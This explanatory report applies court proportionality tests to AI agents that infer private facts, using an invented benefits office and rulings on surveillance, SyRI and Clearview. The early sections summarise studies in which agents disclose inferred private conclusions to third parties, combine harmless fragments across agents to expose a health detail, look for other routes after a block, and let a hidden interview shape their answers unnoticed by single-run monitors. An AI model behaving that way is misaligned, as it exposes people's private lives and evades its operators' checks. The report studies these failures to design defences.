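Agents often switch to a more powerful tool after a failure, so what happens after a block also matters. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that respond to a block by looking for a permitted way to continue. Here, the program offers the agent the only permitted action left, sending the register result to the caseworker. If the agent instead requests a second lookup under the man's name, that request also goes to the caseworker.

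Claim 4472 gives the address of a hostel, where the register lists 40 adults. Because there are more than six, the software reports "Unclear" and passes the case to a caseworker. It withholds the 40 names from the agent and the caseworker, who needs only the claim and the reason for the referral. The caseworker may recognise the hostel and close the check, or ask the claimant directly. A second lookup by room number would require the caseworker's approval.

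Navaie notes that these checks add delay, and that a broken check either stops legitimate work or lets violations through. Navaie recommends testing a new check in "shadow mode" before it blocks anything. A trial on real claimants' files could let the agent read data that the policy forbids, so the office should use invented files.

### How far prompts, training and outside checks help

Option B is fairly easy to enforce because the agent needs only two sources and may make only three statements. But many agents have to write freely about data from several sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that processes someone's expenses. It sees a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". None of these proves that the user wants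 to change jobs, but the assistant combines them, infers that the user does, and says so in a report to the user's manager.

The researchers built 1,000 invented tasks in which the agent could reach a sensitive conclusion only by combining tool results. No task required the agent to disclose that conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

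This increase supports a cap on linking, but a cap would not have solved the problem here, because the rate was already high with two results and the agent needed every one of those results for its legitimate task. Limiting sources is therefore not enough when the necessary data is itself revealing. The researchers designed each task to contain a sensitive conclusion, so the figures do not measure how often agents disclose such conclusions in ordinary use.

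Instructions helped a little. With reasoning on, four of the models disclosed the conclusion in 81.4% of cases. The most effective instruction, to include only what the task required, reduced disclosure to 69.8%, while task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

Training worked better than instructions in a separate test of one model, Qwen3-32B, on 500 new tasks. The researchers trained the model on examples of safe, useful answers and then taught it to prefer them to flawed ones. The trained model still disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 64.8% of cases, down from 78.4%, while the best instruction reduced disclosure to 74.0%. With training, task completion fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.4%.

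A check outside the model can do much better if it has something definite to count. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-30B agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A check that compared each action with the declared purpose made almost no difference (20 of 60). A check that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

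With only 60 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a check, so how much the check helps depends on the model. The running total worked because the software could measure how much the agent had disclosed. No similar counter exists for whether the agent has revealed that the user is looking for a job. An office should therefore define its limits in terms that software can count, such as lookups, fields and recipients.

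### When several agents each know a little

Organisations often divide work among several agents, which may be allowed to answer each other's questions. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests what happens when one agent collects individually harmless answers from the others. In one example, the first agent links customer numbers to names, the second has records of what each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. Together, their answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought heart-monitoring equipment.

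The researchers used 119 scenarios with both harmful and legitimate questions. They gave the attacking agent a correct plan, so they measured something close to the worst case. Some defending agents only reasoned step by step about the data they held. Others also tried to work out what the questioner already knew and wanted. In a third version, the agents shared their question-and-answer histories and voted on each request, and a single vote against blocked it.

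In this table, the first figure in each cell is the share of harmful scenarios in which the attacker failed completely, and the second is the share of legitimate scenarios that succeeded:

| Defending model | Ordinary reasoning | Guessing the questioner's aim | Shared history and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
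| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Having agents guess the questioner's aim stopped most attacks, but it also made Qwen and Gemini refuse many legitimate requests. Sharing histories protected people nearly as well without reducing success on legitimate requests, probably because the agents could see what the questioner had already learned. But about a third of the legitimate scenarios failed under every strategy that scored well, and at least a tenth of the attacks still got some or all of the information when agents shared histories.

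The shared history brings together the fragments that the organisation wanted to keep apart, a disadvantage that these percentages do not measure. It would be safer for ordinary software to hold the history and send each agent only a decision on whether it may answer.

The software also has to follow data from one agent to another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a policy language that can trace an event back through any number of earlier events, including those involving other agents. With a rule written in this language, the office could block a letter that depends on water data even if three agents had passed the result along and none had mentioned water.

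### Bounding what accumulates

The simplest protection against accumulation is a limit on the number of questions. The office's limit of one lookup per claim prevents an agent from building up a history of who moved in and out. But even two questions about groups can reveal the result for one household. Suppose a manager asks how many households in a building have an unlisted adult, and the answer is seven. The manager then asks the same about every flat except number 3, and the answer is six. The difference shows that the household in flat 3 has an unlisted adult.

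Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to the answers. It requires that adding or removing one person's record should barely change the probability of any answer. For two sets of data *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, a system *M* must satisfy the following for every set of possible answers *S*:

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*)

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much an answer can reveal, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. In the simplest form of accounting, the total ε for several answers is the sum of their separate ε values.

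Suppose the office sets ε at 0.1 for each count of households with an unlisted adult. An observer already knows about every other household and thinks there is a 50% chance that one household is in the count. After one answer, the observer can be at most 52.5% sure. After 20 answers, the total ε is 2, so the odds can grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The observer can then be at most 88% sure. If the office allows a total of 1, its software has to stop after ten answers, when the observer can be at most 73% sure.

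A standard differential privacy method for such counts would add noise averaging about 10 households to each answer. This hardly affects the count of 1,500 households that option B flags across the whole office, but it makes a count for a single building useless. Differential privacy therefore suits reports about common mistakes on claim forms. It cannot protect the individual register match, because that match is meant to reveal something about one household.

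Lahjouji and Colaco describe tracking the total across an agent's whole session as an open problem. A separate total for each session would still not be enough for the office, because two agents with a limit of 1 each can together use up 2 when they answer questions about the same claimants. The office needs one total for the data, shared by every agent that can query it.

### Drawing an inference and using it

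A model may infer something that never appears in its answer. Qiao and colleagues compared 4,000 final answers with the reasoning text that the models produced before them. In 440 cases (11%), a sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reasoning text is not a complete record of what the model computed, so there may have been other cases that this comparison could not detect.

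To prevent a model from drawing an inference, the office has to withhold the data that supports it. Deleting the conclusion afterwards, or blocking a sentence that states it, prevents only some of its uses. If the model needs the data for its task, the office cannot be sure that the model will not draw the inference, but the office can still try to ensure that the inference has no effect.

Enforcing the limits while the agent runs is harder than checking its output for private facts. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. The assistant offers 10 o'clock when a calendar entry is an ordinary meeting, but 11 o'clock when the same entry is a confidential job interview. The user is free at both times and neither message mentions the interview, but the private reason has influenced which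 time the assistant offers.

They express the rule by comparing two runs of the agent, *t* and *t′*:

if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and D(hi(*t*)) = D(hi(*t′*)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t′*))

Here, low is the task and other unrestricted input, hi is the sensitive context, and D picks out the part of that context the agent may use for the purpose. The term obs is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the features of it that matter under the policy, such as the times offered. In other words, if two situations differ only in facts the agent may not use, the agent should disclose the same thing in both.

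A single run can never break this rule, because a run compared with itself always gives the same result. A check that looks at one run at a time therefore cannot detect violations without sometimes raising false alarms. Provenance labels do not solve the problem either. Tracking them catches private data copied into a message, and Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it for organisations that can adopt only one advanced control, but the message about 11 o'clock contains no private data to track. Software could treat everything the agent does after reading the private entry as affected by it, but would then block nearly every message.

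Pandey and colleagues found the same difficulty when they used nine language models as judges. Eight never blocked the scheduling example when given one action at a time, and the ninth blocked it in 3 of 30 trials. When given both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials and the other detected it in 17.

The office can make the same comparison before it launches the agent by submitting two invented claims with identical household details and register entries, only one of which mentions cancer treatment. If the agent marks only that claim as urgent or changes its letter, the illness has influenced the result. The office has to decide beforehand which differences count. Pandey and colleagues at first thought they had found a hidden signal in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their software had only counted a word, and the model's phrasing happened to vary. The model had offered the same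 times in both versions, and they found no real violation in 80 trials.

A more dependable solution is to produce the output from permitted data alone. After the matching rule has run, a fresh copy of the model could write the letter, given only the result "Unlisted adult" and the claimant's name and address. This copy would have no information about the cancer treatment, whatever the first copy had inferred. This requires an extra run and makes the letter less considerate, because the second copy cannot offer more time to someone who is ill, though the caseworker still could.

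Stored reasoning text is also a record about the claimant, so it needs its own rule. Deleting all of it would protect claimants better, but it would remove evidence a reviewer might need to find out why the agent treated one claimant differently.

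## Keeping records, independent checks and remedies

An inspector, a claimant who objects or a judge might need to know why the invented benefits office's agent acted as it did. All three court systems treat outside checks as part of a measure's justification, so a measure with a good aim can fail without them. Canadian examples are the judge's permission required in *Bykovets* and the duty of candour that CSIS breached. Judges in Strasbourg and Germany have said more about the records and inspections they expect.

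### Safeguards from the first approval to the last review

The most detailed list is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception. British intelligence services intercepted everything on selected communication links and searched it with software. Analysts could open only messages that matched a "strong" selector or a more complex query. A strong selector is a search term, such as an email address, that can point to one person.

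The court did not forbid bulk interception, and it gave states wide latitude to decide whether they need it. It gave them less latitude in running it, because the intrusion grows as the process moves from a stream of data to one person's messages. It required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and a body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset. There must also be supervision while it runs and an independent review afterwards. The court examines whether a country's law clearly defines eight things:

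1. the grounds for approving bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which the authorities may intercept someone's communications
3. the procedure for approval
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the authorities must destroy the material
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about failures
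8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers to deal with failures

The British system did well on independent checks and remedies. In 2016, an independent commissioner's inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. They chose warrants across different crimes and threats, read the analysts' written reasons, and interviewed staff about anything unclear. An agency then had two months to report what it had done about the inspectors' recommendations. Anyone who believed they had been under surveillance could complain to a special tribunal, even if nobody had notified them. The tribunal could cancel warrants and order the destruction of records.

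The United Kingdom still lost because there were gaps in its safeguards before the searching began. A minister approved the warrants, and the applications did not say what categories of selectors the analysts would use. Analysts had to record why each new selector was necessary and proportionate, by choosing text from a menu and adding their own explanation. But nobody else had to verify that reason before the analyst used a selector linked to an identifiable person. The court held that good inspections and a strong remedy afterwards could not make up for these gaps.

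A benefits office that looks up addresses is far less intrusive, and judges would probably expect less of it. But the ruling is still a reason not to rely mainly on logs. Even with a complete log, an inspector may discover an unjustified search only months later, after a caseworker has read the result.

### Why secret analysis calls for published rules

In its 2023 judgment on police software, the Federal Constitutional Court required the police to record, in each case, why they are analysing particular datasets to prevent particular offences. Data protection officers could not check the analysis effectively without those reasons. Because there may be many analyses, the court allowed independent officers and the police's own officers to share the checks and choose cases at random. More complex software needs safeguards against its high error rates, and the legislature may have to require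 the state to monitor how the software performs over time.

The court also said that a legislature may leave technical details to the police, since such rules need frequent updates. But the legislature must then make sure that the authorities set general criteria for individual cases, document them reliably and publish them.

Vague laws normally become clearer when someone objects to how an official has applied them and a judge explains what they mean. People cannot object if they never learn that software has analysed their data. When they can find out less about their own case, they need to know more about the general rules. Published criteria do not replace lawsuits, but they restrain the authorities and give data protection officers a standard to compare individual cases with.

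Publicity also matters for parliaments, to which the government has to answer. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that this accountability becomes meaningless if members know too little about the software the authorities use.

The Federal Constitutional Court did not say exactly what the additional safeguards must contain, and it did not review the safeguards in Hesse and Hamburg. Organisations therefore have no court-approved record-keeping system to copy.

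### What German legislatures did next

The judgment set off what Bäuerle calls a wave of legislation. The court had demanded improvements without rejecting the tool altogether, as it had in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on security authorities' information powers. Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws, and the federal government and other states began work on their own. Constitutional complaints against two of the new laws were still pending in early September 2026 and may give the court a chance to be more specific about safeguards.

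The federal bills would extend automated data analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach objects that the bills do not resolve important questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal protection. They are part of a larger surveillance package, which would also let the authorities compare the faces of suspects, witnesses and even victims with photographs from the internet.

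The package had apparently not become law by late 2026. The German civil liberties organisation GFF still described it as planned in its year-end donation appeal, *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!* (2026). GFF was trying to raise €50,000 for a constitutional complaint and hoped to start work in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act adds another set of rules. According to Pfeffer's *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026), police analysis tools already regularly count as high-risk AI under the Act, while many of the constitutional limits remain unsettled.

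### The Dutch system that nobody could check

The closest real case to the benefits office is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch system that linked government files to find possible fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. One official example was people who received benefits and were registered at different addresses but actually lived together. The Netherlands had earlier tried something like option C in a project that began in 2005. The authorities checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities by comparing water companies' consumption figures with other records. The data protection authority criticised the project.

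SyRI projects began when public bodies, such as municipalities and the tax administration, asked the minister for social affairs to link their files. The software gave people points for risk indicators, with more points for less probable ones, and compared each person's total with a cut-off. Analysts then looked for false hits. If someone still seemed worth investigating, the minister issued a "risk report", which the public bodies could use for up to 20 months.

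In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges accepted the aim of combating fraud and saw a pressing social need to act. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. The organisations that sued argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court did not require proof in advance that the system worked.

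The law failed because it did not strike a fair balance under Article 8(2). The main problem was that nobody could verify how SyRI worked. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court, because people might otherwise adapt their behaviour. The state said that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, but the judges said they had no way to check this.

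The court could not rule out discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased connections based on low social status or an immigrant background. People also had little chance to defend themselves. The government announced each project in its official gazette and let people ask whether they were in the register of risk reports, but it had no duty to tell them individually.

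No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. Each public body judged whether its own data was necessary. The law allowed 17 categories of data, which were so broad that the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. An advisory group considered each request, but its advice was not binding and its members represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

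The law limited how long the authorities could keep data, and a separate body replaced names with codes before the first analysis. These safeguards could not compensate for the secrecy and the missing review.

The court ruled that the SyRI provisions did not bind the organisations that had successfully sued or the people they represented. It did not condemn all linking of files or all risk profiles, and it distinguished earlier Dutch cases in which the authorities had exchanged a limited set of data and based their profiles on objective criteria. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it left open whether risk reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. It also did not order the state to reveal the model or destroy all the data.

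The judges also said that they could not rely directly on rulings about mass surveillance, because SyRI did not intercept communications. They still objected to the lack of independent review in advance, more than a year before the Strasbourg court made such approval central to its rules on bulk interception. This suggests that an organisation should not dismiss the requirement as one that applies only to intelligence agencies.

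Option B avoids SyRI's main fault because the benefits office can publish its whole matching rule. Publishing it would hardly help people evade the check, since anyone hiding a partner can already guess that the partner should register elsewhere. Option D would be hard to verify even if the office published the agent's instructions, because they would not show what the agent might treat as a clue.

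### A file that a reviewer could audit

The benefits office needs a public file about the scheme and a short confidential record of each check. It will already have written most of the public file while answering the four court questions. The public file contains the purpose statement, the inference register, the results for all four options, the grades with their reasons, and the policy with its matching rule. It should also state the actual storage periods. The European Court of Human Rights criticised the United Kingdom for revealing some of its periods only during the case.

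The confidential record for claim 4471, where the register shows an adult whom the form does not mention, might look like this:

```
CLAIM        4471, current benefit period
REASON       Standard household check
             (entered before the lookup)
POLICY       Version 3
MODEL        Name and version
READ         Claim form: household section
             Register: names and birth dates of adults
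REMOVED      Previous addresses, one child
REFUSED      Social media search
STATEMENT    "Unlisted adult"
EVIDENCE     Register entry, name field
CASEWORKER   Asked the claimant on 12 March
ANSWER       The adult is the claimant's brother
OUTCOME      No change to the payment
CORRECTED    Brother added to the claim form
DELETE       When the time for objecting has passed
```

The program that checks permissions should write the technical entries, because an agent might leave out a search that the program refused. For an ordinary lookup, the caseworker can choose the reason from a menu, as the British analysts did. Caseworkers who had to write an explanation for each of 100,000 identical lookups would soon copy the same sentence each time. Anything unusual, such as a second lookup, needs a reason in the caseworker's own words.

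If the caseworker closed the case on the day the claimant answered, the software would delete the result, leaving no evidence to support a later complaint. The office should keep the case open until the deadline for objecting has passed. It can keep the agent's reasoning text for the same period, but only the reviewer should be able to open it.

The work could be divided like this:

| Task | Who does it | When |
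|---|---|---|
| Approve the purpose, sources and rule together | A body outside the office with the power to refuse | Before launch and before any significant change |
| Approve a second lookup | A colleague who does not handle the claim | Before the lookup |
| Check a sample of records | The office's data protection officer | Every month |
| Check the scheme and a separate sample | The outside body | Every year |
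| Decide complaints | An independent body that can order deletion or stop the checks | Whenever someone complains |

Random sampling is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare abuse. If 1% of the records have a fault, such as a missing reason, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if caseworkers misuse 10 of the 100,000 lookups to check on neighbours or former partners, the same sample has only about a 3% chance of including one of those. The reviewer should therefore also read the records of all second lookups and complaints, and look for caseworkers whose requests the program often refuses.

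About 98,500 checks lead to no flag. The software deletes nearly all of these results on the same day, so a reviewer cannot tell a month later whether a check was correct. The data protection officer therefore has to review a sample before the results are deleted. A sample of 300 a year is just over one per working day.

Unlike an intelligence service, the benefits office has no reason to hide its register checks from the people it searches for. It can explain the checks on the claim form and give the date of the latest one on each claimant's annual statement. If the agent reports an unlisted adult, the caseworker should tell the claimant what the register shows and ask about it before changing any payment.

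The other adult is harder to notify, because a letter might reveal that the claimant receives benefits, which he may not know. The registration office could tell everyone who registers that the benefits office compares addresses. The benefits office would then write to him only if it wanted to use his income or take some other step that affected him.

People should be able to complain without proving that the agent checked them. The Strasbourg court accepts a system without individual notification if anyone who suspects interception can go to an independent body that gives reasons and makes binding decisions. The benefits office should offer both notification and this kind of remedy, because a letter to the claimant will not reach a former tenant who is still in the register.

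When someone reports a mistake, the office has to correct the record that caused it. If the claimant's brother does live in the flat, the agent's statement was true but the claim form was incomplete, so the caseworker adds him to the form and the next check will not flag him again. If the adult it flagged moved out years ago, the register is wrong, and the caseworker should explain how to correct it. If the matching rule misread a name, the office should use the version number to find other open cases that the same fault may have affected.

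The office can use these outcomes to monitor the scheme. If option B's 1,500 flags are spread evenly over a year, there should be about 125 a month, of which about 50 (40%) should lead to an undeclared partner. Fewer than 39 undeclared partners in a month would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so it would be a good reason to look for a fault in the register or the software. The office should separately count the cases in which the adult does not live at the address, because in those cases the statement itself is misleading.

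### Existing assessment forms

An office can model its questions for the necessity test on the British warrant application in *Big Brother Watch*. Applicants had to explain how their methods would cause the least possible intrusion, for the target and for others, and to consider all reasonable alternatives. They also had to provide evidence, as far as practicable, of the other methods they had considered and why these were insufficient. The benefits office's table comparing its four options would serve as this evidence.

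A more recent form, the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), deals with AI. It comes from the technology advisory panel at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees British authorities' use of surveillance powers. It contains 26 questions about four stages of an AI model's life, from concept to the use of its results, and nine for an overall evaluation. The panel states that the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality.

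Several of the panel's questions would improve the benefits office's file. One is why AI is more appropriate than another automated approach, such as fixed rules. For option B, the answer is that fixed rules already do the matching. Another is whether more intrusion during training or testing could reduce intrusion later. A third is whether a person exercises judgement when a result triggers further data collection or another AI tool, which is when an agent may start to investigate someone else.

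IPCO's TAP says that there are no correct or incorrect answers, so a completed form does not by itself show whether a project should go ahead. The benefits office would need to add which results would make it reject an option, such as finding fewer than 600 undeclared partners. It would also need to add whether the people affected will learn about the analysis and how they can complain, since none of the 35 questions covers either.

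The EU's GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Dutch state had carried out one for the SyRI legislation as a whole, before the GDPR applied, and argued that individual projects did not need their own. The Hague District Court did not accept this without further explanation, particularly because the state appeared to have run only five projects under the law. Likewise, the benefits office should not reuse its assessment of the register check if it later wants the agent to read water meters.

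## Where the court test does not carry over to AI agents

The invented benefits office is a public authority, so a claimant could take it to court and make it answer the four questions. Most organisations that run AI agents are companies. Constitutional rights bind them only indirectly, no voter chose them, and they usually decide for themselves whether an inference is justified. Anyone who borrows the test from constitutional law has to make up for these differences.

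### Private companies and rights against the state

In a statement on a new privacy bill, the Department of Justice Canada says section 8 of the Charter protects against unreasonable intrusion by the state. If the invented office were instead a private pension fund that stops paying a survivor's pension when the recipient finds a new partner, it could run the same agent on the same 100,000 people, and they could not invoke section 8 against it.

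German courts narrow this gap by interpreting private law in the light of constitutional rights, which lawyers call indirect effect. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a woman who had claimed on her disability insurance. Her insurer wanted a general authorisation to question doctors, hospitals and other insurers about her. She offered to authorise each enquiry separately, but the insurer refused to pay, and the civil courts sided with it. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the civil courts had not protected her informational self-determination, because she had no real chance to negotiate the terms and less intrusive arrangements were possible. In 2019, the court added that a private company as dominant as the state can have duties close to the state's, or even equal to them.

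The European Court of Human Rights applies privacy rights to companies indirectly, through the state's positive duty to protect people from each other. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded a week of an employee's online messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account for personal messages. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court found a violation of Article 8 because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring, why it needed to monitor him and whether something less intrusive would have worked. National courts must also consider the extent of the monitoring, its consequences for the employee and the safeguards he had.

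These questions would suit an agent that reads employees' messages. But the Strasbourg case was against Romania, which lost, and the employer was not a party. An employee also has to sue in the national courts before going to Strasbourg, which requires knowing about the monitoring.

Canada has a more direct rule. Section 5(3) of its private-sector privacy act (PIPEDA) allows a company to collect, use or disclose personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In *Eastmond v. Canadian Pacific Railway* (2004), an employee objected to cameras in a railway yard. The Federal Court asked whether the cameras met a specific need, whether they were likely to work, whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit, and whether a less invasive method would do. The Privacy Commissioner had asked the same questions and ruled against the railway, but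 the court ruled in its favor.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would write similar factors into a new statute:

| Factor in the bill | Nearest court question |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the information | Severity |
| Legitimate business needs | Legitimate aim |
| Effectiveness in meeting those needs | Suitability |
| Less intrusive means "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits" | Necessity |
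| Loss of privacy proportionate to the benefits, given the safeguards | Balancing |

The bill's version of necessity favours the company. The pension fund could argue that option B's 600 partners are not a benefit comparable to option D's 800, or that checking the register costs more. D would then reach the balancing step, as it does under the strict German test. The bill is better on inferences, because it defines personal information to include information "that is inferred about the individual". *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA* (Gittens, Poirier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the definitions in the current federal act and in the Alberta and British Columbia acts do not mention inferred information.

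Companies will not have to comply soon. In late August, the bill's official progress page, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed no activity at second reading. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the act is not expected to take effect until about 2030.

### What happened to Clearview AI

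The Clearview cases show that a rule about appropriate purposes can block a business model. DWW's *Clearview AI breached BC privacy law, appeal court holds* describes how the American company copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police forces and other authorities. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* reports that Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview had not obtained consent and had no reasonable or appropriate purpose.

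British Columbia's commissioner ordered Clearview AI to stop collecting photographs of people in the province and to use its best efforts to delete those it had. Clearview replied that this was impossible, that the photographs were publicly available and that its purpose was reasonable, according to Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply* (2025). The first court to review the order rejected these arguments. Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban* reports that Clearview had told an Illinois court how it could exclude people there, and that the commissioner could reasonably expect the same in British Columbia. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the commissioner's findings in February 2026, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026). In Alberta, a court held that mass identification for a commercial purpose was not an appropriate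 use of the images even though people had posted them publicly, according to Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta*.

Courts rarely reject a government measure because of its aim, but Clearview's purpose was one of the main reasons it lost. A company that wants to identify strangers for money lacks an elected legislature's mandate to decide which problems deserve public action. A company that runs an agent should therefore spend more time on the first question, about purpose, than a court would when reviewing a statute.

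The law firm Osler notes that British Columbia's law still applied to Clearview after the company stopped marketing there, because its software kept collecting faces from the province and this was enough of a connection. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) covers a hearing in October about whether the company is exempt from British data protection law because it serves foreign police. The campaign group Privacy International argues that it is not. If Clearview wins, its work could count as state activity when people in Britain invoke data protection law, even though British courts have no power over the states concerned.

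The Supreme Court of Canada may soon clarify whether Canada's federal privacy act is about balancing at all. It heard the appeal in *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment, and its docket still listed no decision in early September. The dispute is about consent and security rather than section 5(3), but CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic that intervened, argued that the act recognises a privacy right and regulates companies' commercial needs, and that "balancing" is the wrong metaphor. CIPPIC thought some judges seemed receptive. If the court agrees, a company could find it harder to treat its need for an inference as equal to a person's privacy.

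### When everything an agent could do counts

The Federal Constitutional Court judged the police software in Hesse by everything the law permitted police to do with it. By analogy, any general-purpose agent that can open someone's mail, files, calendar and browser would get the highest severity grade before doing anything, whether it books trains or investigates claimants. The grades would then no longer help anyone choose between such agents.

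Access that an agent does not need is a real risk even if the agent has never used it. Biéchy and colleagues found that agents sometimes open a confidential record when a less intrusive source would do, so it would be a mistake to grade agents by their usual behaviour.

A better solution is to grade each task separately, provided software limits what the agent can do during that task. Darapaneni and colleagues want controls on inferences, tools and actions to apply when the agent acts, in addition to ordinary data access controls. The benefits office could use the same model to draft letters and to match addresses. The agent would receive one name, one address and an approved result for a letter, and the fields option B needs for a match. The two tasks could be graded separately as long as the software withdraws the permissions after each task and carries no notes from one to the other.

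The analogy with a statute is weak in one respect, because Hesse could not widen police powers without its parliament, while an administrator can give an agent a browser in a minute. A technical limit should therefore lower the grade only if the people who would benefit from removing it cannot remove it on their own, and an instruction in a prompt should not lower it at all.

Better models can infer more from the same permitted data, so the office should grade each source by what a very capable model might learn from it. Option B can keep its low grade because conventional software does the matching and only three statements can leave the system.

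### When each inference passes but the total is too much

Proportionality review normally examines one measure at a time. In 2005, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a man suspected of involvement in bomb attacks. The police had tracked him by satellite and, at the same time, filmed his front door and intercepted his calls. The court upheld the surveillance but warned that several measures together can intrude more than any one of them, and said prosecutors must know about all of them. In a 2010 case about storing everyone's telephone and internet traffic data, it said the legislature must consider existing data collections before adding another.

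The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel responded by calling for an *Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*, an overall account of surveillance. Under this approach, a law can be unacceptable because of the surveillance measures already in force, even if it would be acceptable on its own. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg later designed a "surveillance barometer", which counts how often the authorities use different powers and gives more weight to intrusive ones.

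Critics can fairly ask what unit such an account should use and when the total becomes too high. The court has not set a numerical limit. Even so, the account requires the legislature to consider the laws together, which a separate review of each law does not.

Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the invented office approves five checks, on partners, savings, jobs, rent and stays abroad. On Alexy's scale, each is a light interference (1) that serves a moderately important aim (2), with reliable facts on both sides, so each scores ½ and passes. The interferences add up to 5 and the aims to 10, so the five checks together still score ½.

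But anyone who sees all five results knows who a claimant lives with, what she owns, where she works and when she travels. If that profile is a serious interference (4) and the aim is still to pay the right benefit (2), the result is 2 and the combination fails. The office should therefore enter and grade the combined profile as a separate item in its inference register. If the profile fails, the office can drop some of the checks or keep the five results apart, so that no caseworker or agent sees them together. Limits on lookups and combinations, which the office needs anyway, help enforce this decision.

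No organisation can add up all the inferences that different organisations draw about a person. A claimant's bank, employer, insurer and pension fund may each run an agent that draws a few modest conclusions about her. A parliament can list its own surveillance laws, but nobody has a list of all these private inferences. If companies had to publish their registers, a regulator could see where they overlap. Until then, an organisation can check whether it is buying conclusions from others and count those as its own.

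### When the operator judges its own case

In court, someone argues against the measure, an independent judge decides, and a higher court may read the reasons. An organisation that applies the test to its own agent has none of these checks, and its staff know what the project cost and what a refusal would mean for it.

Under the bill before the House of Commons of Canada, a company could use personal information without consent if its legitimate interest outweighs the foreseeable harm to the person, a reasonable person would expect the use, and the purpose is not to influence that person's behaviour or decisions. Beforehand, the company would have to describe its interest, assess the likely harm and take reasonable steps to reduce it. It would also have to show the regulator the description and assessment on request. The company would therefore weigh its own interest against the harm first,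 and perhaps nobody else would check its judgment.

Written reasons are still better than none, because a regulator or a court can test them later. But the federal Privacy Commissioner currently has little power to do this. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026), the commissioner cannot make binding orders and must ask the court for one within a year of publishing the findings. The office's investigation into Google's search results ended on 27 August 2025, and it announced its application to the court on 28 August 2026. Guidance doesn't solve this problem because, as Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026) points out, a regulator's interpretation may be persuasive but doesn't have the force of legislation.

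Under the bill, fines could reach C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, and according to the law firm Gowling WLG, people could sue for damages once a breach had been established. The firm also notes that the regulator would have to consider economic growth, competition and innovation. An outside judge is less useful if it must also promote the industry. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page, objects that enforcement would move from the independent commissioner to a commission appointed by the Cabinet.

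Bureaucracy can provide some opposition inside an organisation. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that private software can make police work more efficient by removing delays that also serve as a check on the state. For example, an officer who must ask another department for a file may have to explain why, but an agent with direct access to the file doesn't have to ask.

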